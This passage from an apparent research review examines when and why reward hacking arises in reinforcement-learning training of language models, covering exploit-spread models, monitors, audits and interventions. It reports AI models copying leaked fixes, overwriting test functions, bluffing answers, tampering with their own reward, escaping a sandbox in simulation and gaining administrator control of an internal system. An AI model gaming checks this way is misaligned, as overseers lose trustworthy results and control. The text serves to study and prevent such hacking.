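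These averages cover different tasks, whereas group-relative training compares rollouts on the same task. If the model tampered mainly on hard tasks, the averages would make tampering look less effective than it was. The figures are still useful for judging the saturation explanation, because retrieval already had an advantage when the pass rate on the training data was 60%, with 40% of the reward still available.

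The size of that advantage may help explain why hacking takes time to spread. Rollouts without solution retrieval passed about 59% of the time, 13 percentage points less than those with it. In the two-behaviour model, an exploit with this lead takes about 21 units of time to grow from 4% to 40% of rollouts. If honest work succeeds 20% of the time, an exploit that always works takes only 3.5 units to grow by the same amount. An exploit with a modest advantage can therefore spread late in training even without a reward ceiling.

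### A rising pass rate and falling clean performance

The team then trained a Qwen model with and without a monitor that checked each rollout for signs of retrieval and similar shortcuts and penalised the model for them. Averaged across three software benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed but triggered the monitor was 28.57% without monitoring during training and 0.56% with it. Clean performance, the share that passed without triggering the monitor, was 40.22% without monitoring during training and 60.53% with it.

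Adding the two shares gives an overall pass rate of about 69% without monitoring and 61% with it. The monitored model passed fewer tests but solved more tasks without exploits. Because the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, the 0.56% figure excludes any exploits it couldn't detect.

The team's figures also reveal how often flagged and unflagged attempts passed. The table covers the model trained without monitoring.

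| Benchmark | Overall pass rate | Attempts flagged | Pass rate when flagged | Pass rate when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78% | 51% | 80% | 75% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74% | 31% | 76% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54% | 31% | 67% | 48% |

The model failed almost half of its attempts on SWE-bench Pro even when hacks counted as passes, which doesn't look like saturation. Flagged attempts also outperformed unflagged ones by the widest margin on this benchmark, where honest success was lowest, as the scarcity argument predicts. Yet the monitor flagged attempts most often on SWE-bench Verified, where unflagged attempts did best, so honest success alone evidently didn't determine how often the model hacked. The published fixes for SWE-bench Verified may have been easier to find.

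In the unmonitored run, clean performance fell sharply late in training, even though the ordinary pass rate could keep rising. Clean performance counts every hacked pass as a failure, so it can fall even if the model is no worse at programming. It equals (1 − *x*)*s*, where *x* is the exploit share and *s* is the honest success rate. If *s* stays at 75% while *x* rises from zero to 51%, clean performance falls from 75% to 37%.

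The final results fit this interpretation. On SWE-bench Verified, the unmonitored model's unflagged attempts passed 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the monitored model. This doesn't prove that the unmonitored model was better at programming, because it may have looked up fixes mainly for harder tasks and worked honestly on easier ones. But it does show that clean performance can fall without a loss of skill.

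The suddenness of the fall isn't good evidence for a ceiling either. Suppose an exploit starts at 0.1% of rollouts and its log odds rise by 0.05 per step. Its share reaches 10% after 94 steps and 90% after another 88. The process doesn't change, but on an ordinary plot the exploit seems to appear late and suddenly.

Saturation could still have contributed, because some of the remaining tasks may have been impossible to solve honestly. A better test would compare the highest clean performance in the unmonitored run with the final clean performance in the monitored run. If the unmonitored run peaked well below the monitored run's 60.53%, clean performance still had room to improve when hacking took over. If the two values were similar, the result would fit the saturation explanation.

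### Hacking that developers discovered late

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the clearest example of late detection. It reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had a propensity to hack that the company "did not detect until late in training". This statement does not establish when the hacking began.

Anthropic then built tools to detect such behaviour during training, starting with a few classifiers and ending with an automated review of every environment. (An environment is a training task or family of tasks, together with its software and reward.) In February 2026, the company saw signs of hacking in the training run for Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. The model had begun writing notes to a reviewer, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty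 by adding excessive disclaimers.

Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that it says predated the behaviour, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again. The episode shows that such behaviour can become noticeable within days, but Anthropic doesn't say how far into the run this happened or what the reward was at the time. The behaviour might also have been present at the earlier checkpoint, at a rate too low to notice.

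By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, so the figure doesn't measure hacking alone. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed the monitor's correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

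OpenAI took longer to notice an exploit in 2026. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's (2026) review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, using it to pass messages and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the activity caused a crash in early July. This was a broader security failure than fooling a verifier, but it shows how long an exploit can go unnoticed while training continues.

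In March 2025, OpenAI researchers published excerpts from models' written reasoning in which the models planned exploits during training. Reading this reasoning can reveal hacks that the reward doesn't, but a person or program still has to find the relevant rollouts.

Rare exploits are easy to miss. Reviewers who read 200 random rollouts and recognise every hack they see still have an 82% chance of seeing none if hacks make up 0.1% of rollouts, and a 13% chance if they make up 1%. Random inspection therefore tends to find an exploit only after training has made it more common. A report of hacking late in training could reflect an exploit that spread slowly, late detection, or both.

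Developers also bias the evidence by removing the exploits they find in trial runs. The exploits that remain in a final run tend to be rarer, slower to spread or harder to detect. The Qwen team, for example, had closed a known leak before its model found new ways to obtain the fixes. Even if most exploits appeared early in unprotected training, the ones developers saw in final runs would tend to appear late.

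### One test across early and late checkpoints

Late detection can't explain a trend that appears when researchers apply the same test to saved checkpoints from a single run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, did this with checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a run that trained capabilities without safety training.

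The researchers wanted to know whether the model followed what it believed a grader would reward, even against the wishes of a user or developer. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. They then measured how much more often each copy used the style that graders preferred in its own documents, a difference they call the grader gap.

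The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero and changed less. This helps rule out the explanation that later checkpoints absorbed all the invented documents more readily. In a separate test, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion.

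A model can learn an exploit as a habit without responding to the grader's preference, and a model that follows that preference may still work honestly. But the two behaviors can occur together. Højmark and colleagues measured a grader gap of 86 points in a version of the open model GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to hack, compared with 33 in the original. The gap changed much less in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5.

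The o3 result is good evidence that some reward-related tendencies grow during training, but it doesn't identify the cause. The later checkpoints were more capable and had also received more reinforcement, and the published account doesn't relate the grader gap to the training reward.

Not every kind of misbehaviour grows this way. In a later assessment of security incidents, Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing its task. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they didn't become more common over training. Anthropic took this as a sign that its environments didn't directly reward the behaviour. Greater capability alone apparently didn't make the model reason this way more often.

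Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence about timing. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero hacked substantially more. This result supports a link between reinforcement learning and hacking, but it doesn't show whether hacking increased early in training, late or gradually.

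### Frequent hacking far below the ceiling

Some developers have described frequent hacking at low pass rates. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run on a mixture of tasks, models copied exposed solutions in 12.33% of rollouts on CodeWorld, a set of coding tasks. They did so in 42.84% of the rollouts that earned a positive reward.

Hacks made up 12.33% of all rollouts and 42.84% of passing rollouts. If both percentages describe the same set of rollouts, the pass rate was at most 0.1233/0.4284, or about 29%, which it would reach only if every hack passed. The headroom was therefore at least 71%, so the reward was far below its maximum. However, "early" describes when the run took place in the project, not the training step at which the hacking appeared.

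*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model for writing fast programs for graphics processors, links hacking to tasks that are too hard. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference program instead of writing its own. The paper explains this by the scarcity argument, including the large advantage that normalisation gives to rare passes.

The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, partly to reduce this problem. The new model still sometimes hacked, but more subtly, by rewriting only the easy parts of a program and not the part most worth improving. Greater capability can thus make a crude exploit less necessary and a subtler one possible. Rogero also finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more.

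### A run in which detected hacking stayed rare

Few developers report how often hacking occurs throughout training, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) does. In the final runs of a smaller and a larger model, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts while scores on three benchmarks rose overall. This suggests that greater capability alone does not make hacking common.

But the developers had taken unusual precautions. They removed leaked solutions and restricted network access, then repeatedly asked another model to search the environments for exploits until it found none that worked. During training, a grader model set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, which removed the signal that would have reinforced them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how greater capability would affect hacking in an unprotected run, and the 2% excludes exploits that escaped detection.

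Separate audits found that models trained without the grader model increasingly wrote code that was more likely to pass the tests but was unnecessary, hid errors or weakened checks. In a comparison run without the grader, rollouts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and gains in the pass rate were hard to sustain.

This most closely matches the broader meaning of saturation, in which reward stops rising well below its maximum. But the length limit alone could have held down the pass rate, and the audits don't show that the stall came before the workarounds. Some of the code was poor engineering rather than reward hacking.

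*MiMo-V2.6* also shows why "late" is hard to compare across runs. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts (1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each), 98 times the 256 per step that Lyu and colleagues used. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts would appear two or three times in one MiMo step. Rare exploits appear sooner when batches are large, but they may have less time to spread if the run has few updates.

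### Separating capability from slow multiplication

Given the available pass rates, saturation is the weakest of the four explanations for these reports. Growing capability and slow multiplication are harder to tell apart because both allow hacking to increase rapidly at any pass rate, and both can make it more common as training continues.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking an early and a late checkpoint from a run in which exploits earned no reward, then training both on the same tasks with a verifier with a known weakness. They would first adjust the checkpoints so that both attempted the exploit equally often. If the late checkpoint reached a 10% exploit share much sooner, its greater capability would be a likely reason. If both took about the same time, slow multiplication of exploits would be the better explanation.

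The researchers would also need to measure how often each checkpoint's exploit attempts and honest attempts succeeded. A more capable model might carry out the exploit more reliably, which would speed the exploit's spread, but it would also solve more tasks honestly, which would slow that spread. If the exploit's success rate rose from 60% to 90% while the honest success rate rose from 20% to 70%, the exploit's advantage would fall from 40 percentage points to 20. Greater capability can therefore delay hacking even when it makes the exploit easier to carry out.

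Both explanations are probably incomplete, because experiments by Beigi and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues showed that how long an exploit takes to appear also depends on what the model has already learned and on the training recipe.

### Checkpoint data that could date the start

Developers could test all four explanations with data that many of them probably already store. They would need rollouts from regular checkpoints on a fixed sample of tasks, a record of which rollouts passed, and a single monitor to run on every checkpoint's rollouts after training. Using the same monitor throughout would prevent better detection from looking like a rise in hacking.

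Suppose such a review found these exploit shares:

| Training step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 300 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 400 | 6% | 6% |
| 500 | 21% | 21% |

In both runs, a developer who noticed hacking only above 5% would report it at step 400. In run A, the odds of an exploit roughly quadruple every 100 steps, which is consistent with slow multiplication, and the first hack found in the review is at step 100. In run B, hacking starts abruptly, which suggests that the model gained a new ability or that something in its training changed. The developer would need enough rollouts to tell these two patterns apart, because even with 1,000 per checkpoint, an exploit rate of 0.1% would produce no hacks 37% of the time.

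Measuring how often the model solves tasks without hacking at each checkpoint would test the saturation explanation. If this honest success rate levelled off before the exploit share rose, saturation would remain plausible, particularly if adding new solvable tasks delayed the rise. If the honest success rate was still improving when the exploit share rose, saturation couldn't be the cause. The overall pass rate isn't enough because successful hacks raise it.

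A fixed sample matters because developers often change the tasks during training. For example, in *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) raised the time limit for tasks as training progressed and used schedules to choose the environments and tasks. A longer time limit gives the model more opportunities to find an exploit, and a new environment may contain an exploit that earlier ones lacked.

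Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system meant to contain it), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's released models.

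The company's summary describes the trained model's behaviour but doesn't give its hack rate and reward at each step, so it shows a consequence of heavy hacking but not when the hacking began. Checkpoint data from that run would be especially informative if compared with data from a second run in which the same 80 environments supplied only 5% of the tasks. The second run would initially reward exploits in those environments about a twentieth as often. If hacking appears late because exploits multiply slowly, it should take off much later in the second run, even if the pass rate on those environments starts at the same level.

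## Whether monitoring or changing headroom prevents hacking

Reviewing saved checkpoints can show when hacking began only if the monitor recognises hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies on warning signs in the reward curve instead of such a monitor can work in general.

### What the training record can't show

Suppose two training runs share the same tasks, verifier, starting model and random choices. They differ only in what counts as correct, for instance because the user in one run wants something the tests don't check. Every accepted response is correct in one run, but some are hacks in the other. Training depends on correctness only through the verifier, so both runs produce the same responses, rewards and updates. Their logs are identical even if the developer records every response and gradient. Three results follow if the verifier accepts all correct work.

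- Proposition 4.1 concerns detection. A monitor that uses only the training record raises an alarm equally often in both cases. If it catches hacks 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when there are none.
- Proposition 4.2 concerns identification. Even if the developer knows that hacks exist, no monitor can guarantee the right label for an accepted response. For any such response, some definition of correctness fits the record and makes the monitor wrong at least half the time.
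- Proposition 4.3 concerns control. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses. Swapping the labels of the two leaves the record unchanged, so an update that reduces hacks under one labelling reduces correct responses under the other.

These proofs rule out guarantees that hold for every possible definition of correctness, but in practice developers know things about the task that aren't in the record. For example, they can see that a print statement where a test should be isn't a repair. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so that they could tell when hacking began, and explored an agent that looks for this point in training logs. Such an agent can apply its own standard for a good response, so its success wouldn't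 contradict the proofs.

Headroom could still help predict the risk of hacking. Researchers could label the hacks in past runs, measure how often hacking followed a given pass rate or share of all-fail groups, and apply the pattern to a new run. The prediction would depend on the new run resembling the old ones, which researchers can't confirm from its reward log. Lyu and colleagues' expected-advantage score uses the pass rate in a similar way, together with direct tests of each exploit.

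### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues get around these limits by adding audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. In a small simulated problem, simply pushing the model away from hacks found by audits made both hacks and correct responses less common at first, because the two share parameters.

The researchers therefore remove any part of the correction that would change how fast the pass rate is growing at that moment. If the correction then slows the growth of hacks, correct responses grow faster by the same amount, because every accepted response is either correct or a hack. Hacks become less common if the correction is stronger than the reward's push toward them.

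The researchers tested this on the digit-replacement task, in which a model could earn the reward by copying a faulty hint. After training with ordinary GRPO, only 2.2% of test responses were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited about a quarter of them.

Audits were cheap and exact here because software could compute the right digits. In a run with 256 rollouts per step and a pass rate of 0.8, auditing a quarter of the accepted rollouts would take about 51 audits per step, or 10,000 over 200 steps. A program can handle that many, but paying an engineer to review that many software repairs would be expensive. Auditing fewer responses saves money but makes the estimated correction noisier.

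Developers more often use an automated monitor instead of the audit and penalise whatever it flags, as the Qwen team did. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties with other methods in two environments that induce hacking in Qwen3-4B, one of which lets the model overwrite its tests. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Imperfect monitors and differences between runs remained problems.

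### Four interventions and what the views predict

Audits and penalties change which behaviour earns reward. Other interventions change how long training lasts, which tasks it uses or what the verifier accepts. The three explanations of hacking predict different effects from these interventions.

| Intervention | Saturation | Scarcity | Starting frequency and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when reward levels off | Helps, because later gains come mostly from hacks | Often too late, because exploits spread fastest while honest success is low | Helps only if the exploit is still rare |
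| Drop solved tasks | Helps, by restoring headroom | Harms, by leaving a harder mix | Brings hacking forward by concentrating training |
| Remove tasks that honest work can't solve | Modest version: helps. Strong version: harms, because reward moves closer to its ceiling | Helps | Helps only if the exploit earned much of its reward there |
| Renew the verifier with hidden tests | Helps until the model outgrows the new tests | Helps if it blocks the exploit, harms if it mainly makes honest work harder | Helps by lowering the exploit's acceptance rate, preferably before training |

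An intervention can also seem to prevent hacking merely because it slows all learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) guards against this by tracking the training reward alongside scores from a stronger judge.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule with a guarantee. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Any reward then corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies, and the training reward and the true reward point in somewhat different directions. If the angle between them is at most *θ*, the developer should stop at the first update for which

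gain in training reward / size of the policy change < sin(*θ*) × steepest possible gain

Suppose *θ* is 30°. The rule ends training once each unit of change increases the training reward by less than half of the maximum possible amount. The policy is then moving in a direction more than 60° from the training reward, so a true reward 30° further away could start to fall. If *θ* is 10°, training can continue until the rate of increase drops to 17% of the maximum.

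This gives the saturation view some theoretical support, because the return on each change tends to shrink during training. But the rule depends on the slope of the reward curve rather than its height, so it could end a run at a pass rate of 0.4.

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a bound on *θ*, which is information about correctness that the training record doesn't contain. For a badly flawed verifier, with *θ* close to 90°, the rule would allow almost no training.

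Later work on language models uses more practical signals. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled ten answers per question while the model could see the rubric, and measured how much less probable the same answers became without it. The difference shrinks as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the independent panel's reward peaked. With weak judges, the training judge's reward did not reveal this peak, because it was still at or near its highest at the end of training.

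Even a perfectly timed stop would have helped little. Stopping the weak-judge run at its peak would have raised its final score on the outside medical test by only 0.016. The strong-judge run ended at 0.316, which is 0.023 above that peak. The weak judge was already giving many undeserved credits at the first measurement, so stopping could have limited the hacking but not prevented it.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes using a hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B against a learned reward model. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to models from ordinary training, whether or not that training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run after several consecutive declines on a held-out evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint, but its tests used synthetic training curves.

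None of these language-model methods requires the training reward to level off first. In Lyu and colleagues' paired runs, exploits became established only on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training. Intervening only after the reward saturated on those problems would probably have been too late.

### Dropping solved tasks

In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the model always solves 700, solves 200 half the time and never solves 100. Dropping the 700 lowers the mean reward from 0.8 to 0.33 and so raises the average headroom from 0.2 to 0.67, but the headroom on each remaining task is unchanged. The share of tasks the model never solves rises from a tenth to a third.

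The solved tasks produced only groups in which every rollout passed, so they gave an exploit no advantage. Without them, each step draws 3.3 times as many rollouts from the remaining 300 tasks, where an exploit can earn an advantage. Hacking should therefore rise sharply in fewer steps, though not in fewer rollouts on those tasks. Replacing the solved tasks with new ones that the model can learn is safer, because it adds reachable headroom.

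The filter can also keep tasks with faulty tests. For the weakest test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, every sample from the untrained model that passed the suite failed a stricter set of tests. During training, 76.8% of the groups on these tasks contained both passes and failures, so a filter that drops uniform groups would have kept them. But if an exploit works every time, the tasks it passes look solved and the filter drops them. This stops further reinforcement on those tasks, but only after the exploit has come to dominate the model's answers.

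Solved tasks can also protect what a model already does well. If its performance on them slips, some rollouts fail, so groups contain both successes and failures, and training corrects the mistake. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show what can happen without such tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to judge whether short Python programs were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward, even when the program was faulty and the answer was a bluff. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that exposed a fault.

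When the researchers trained only on faulty programs, the model recognised 92% of held-out faulty programs after 10 steps, compared with 26% when the training set also included correct ones. But by step 30 it judged none of the held-out correct programs to be correct, down from 80% before training. This was a single run, and the researchers didn't choose which programs to remove based on what the model had mastered. Still, it shows that training only on the remaining tasks can lead a model to answer the removed ones wrongly.

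### Removing tasks that honest work can't solve

In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the model ends up always solving 80 and never solving 20. Removing those 20 raises the mean reward from 0.8 to 1 and cuts the total reward that an always-successful exploit could add from 20 to zero, so the headroom and the incentive to hack both disappear. The strong saturation view instead predicts that hacking should increase as the mean reward reaches its ceiling, so this intervention would be an especially useful test.

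The evidence is indirect. The Qwen team's task-quality filter improved coding scores, but the comparison didn't measure hacking. Anthropic's freeze on new environments shows that a company may consider repairs worth a month's delay, but it doesn't show how much hacking those repairs prevent.

The main drawback of filtering tasks by pass rate alone is that it removes hard but sound tasks along with impossible ones, because pass rates don't distinguish the two. Having a reviewer or a stronger model check each task keeps more of the sound tasks but costs more.

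A developer could instead keep doubtful tasks and reward the model for saying that it can't solve them, but the model can exploit this by saying so even on tasks it could solve. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. At the model's starting accuracy of 70%, answering has a positive expected reward only if the penalty is below about 2.3. The model kept answering when the penalty was about 2.9, presumably because it improved during training, but nearly always said "I don't know" when the penalty was about 8.9.

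### Renewing the verifier with hidden tests

The model can't read hidden tests, so it can't copy their expected answers into its code. Hidden tests reduce an exploit's exposure by lowering its acceptance rate. For example, if an exploit is accepted 80% of the time and earns four rewards per step, hidden tests that accept it 10% of the time cut this to 0.5 rewards per step. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no exploit took hold below 1.92 rewards per step.

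However, stricter tests can make exploits more rewarding than honest work. Suppose they also reject careless repairs, which lowers the honest success rate from 60% to 40%. An exploit that still works 50% of the time used to earn less reward than honest work and now earns more. New tests therefore need to reject exploits more effectively than they reject honest attempts.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares weak and stronger tests in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed before the results existed. The weak version used the original tests for a set of short Python problems, about three per problem. The stronger version replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model was trained on the same 250 problems with each version, in five runs of 400 steps.

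The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the stronger tests gave an advantage of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The upper confidence bound on that advantage was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5.

Accepted programs that failed the stronger tests made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. An audit found that about half of these programs were wrong, while many others failed because the stronger tests were faulty. The problem with the most wrong programs had 55, all different, and untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no increase, although one of these experiments could have missed a modest rise.

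The starting-frequency view can explain this result. Each wrong program earned reward only on its own problem, so training had no reusable behaviour to strengthen, whereas replacing the test function works on every problem. The experiment is also mild evidence against the idea that models soon learn to exploit any fixed verifier, but the models were too small and the tasks too short to show what a frontier model would do.

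Repairing the test suites can take little work. Sampling 16 solutions per problem before training predicted where wrong programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing 18 of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the false passes.

Developers can also update the reward during a run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read rollouts and write penalties for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour. Without the penalties, the reward kept rising but scores on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Adding them allowed longer training and gave better results. This supports the Qwen team's advice to keep updating the verifier, but it doesn't show that a reward ceiling causes hacking, because preference scores like these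 generally have no fixed maximum.

### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Some verifier errors may not be worth fixing. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and deliberately corrupted the rewards. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every pass and failure for a whole group.

If this happens with probability *ε*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*ε* times its correct value. At 20% noise, training still pushes in the right direction on average, at 60% of its original strength. The observed score was within 1 percentage point of clean training at noise levels up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, such as 2.9 points at 20% noise.

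The noise changed every time a problem came up and didn't depend on what the model wrote, so the model couldn't exploit it. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with judge models, the results varied more. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score on the real tests peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. They ran each judge only once and didn't identify a particular exploit.

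Rad and colleagues recommend estimating early on how much more often the verifier accepts correct responses than incorrect ones. They also warn that accepting incorrect responses is often more damaging than rejecting correct ones, even when the gap between the two acceptance rates stays the same. An average over ordinary responses can still miss a single reliable exploit, so developers also need to test for specific exploits.

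### An experiment that would separate the views

Bottman and Oblomkov have already run an experiment close to the one needed. In logic puzzles, their model could get a guaranteed reward by bluffing that a statement followed from the rules, or a reward 1.39 times as large by correctly showing that it didn't. Honest attempts therefore yielded a higher average reward only if they succeeded more than 72% of the time.

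The starting model succeeded 66% of the time, and extra training raised this to 77%. Both versions initially answered honestly on about 95% of the relevant puzzles. After 160 more training steps with the bluff available, the original answered honestly on 20–47% of them and the improved version on 78–82%, in three runs each. Higher honest success thus protected the model when the exploit and its starting frequency were nearly the same for both versions. But the extra training also changed how the model handled other puzzles, so the success rate may not be the only cause.

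A control from the same study offers a way to remove this confound. The researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that paid honest attempts at random, at a fixed rate, whether or not they were right. A new experiment could use such a lottery to set the honest success rate directly:

1. Choose programming tasks of similar difficulty and one exploit that always works, such as overwriting the test function. Software can then label every hack exactly.
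2. Fine-tune the model until it attempts the exploit in 1% of rollouts on every task.
3. Assign each task at random to a lottery that pays honest attempts 20%, 60% or 95% of the time. Also do separate runs at each rate, because an exploit can spread between tasks within a run.
4. Restore the real verifier and train on two further task sets, one fully solvable and one in which a fifth of the tasks are impossible. After reward levels off, continue for three times as many steps.

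| View | Lottery runs | Solvable tasks after reward levels off | Partly impossible tasks after reward levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong saturation | Hacking spreads fastest at 95% | Hacking speeds up | Hacking speeds up |
| Scarcity | Hacking spreads fastest at 20% | Hacking stops growing | Hacking keeps growing |
| Starting frequency and recipe | Similar speed at all three rates | No change linked to the plateau | No change linked to the plateau |

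In the two-behaviour model without normalisation, the exploit would take about 6, 11 and 92 units of time to reach half of all rollouts at the three lottery rates. The 16-fold difference between the fastest and slowest cases should be visible despite the large variation Deng and colleagues found between identical runs, but five or more runs per condition would make the comparison more reliable.

Repeating the lottery runs with GRPO's normalisation and dynamic sampling would test how much the training recipe affects the onset of hacking. By the earlier calculation for groups of eight, these settings should shrink the gap between the 20% and 95% conditions to about 6-fold. If they changed the onset more than the lottery rate did, developers would gain more from adjusting the recipe than from managing headroom.
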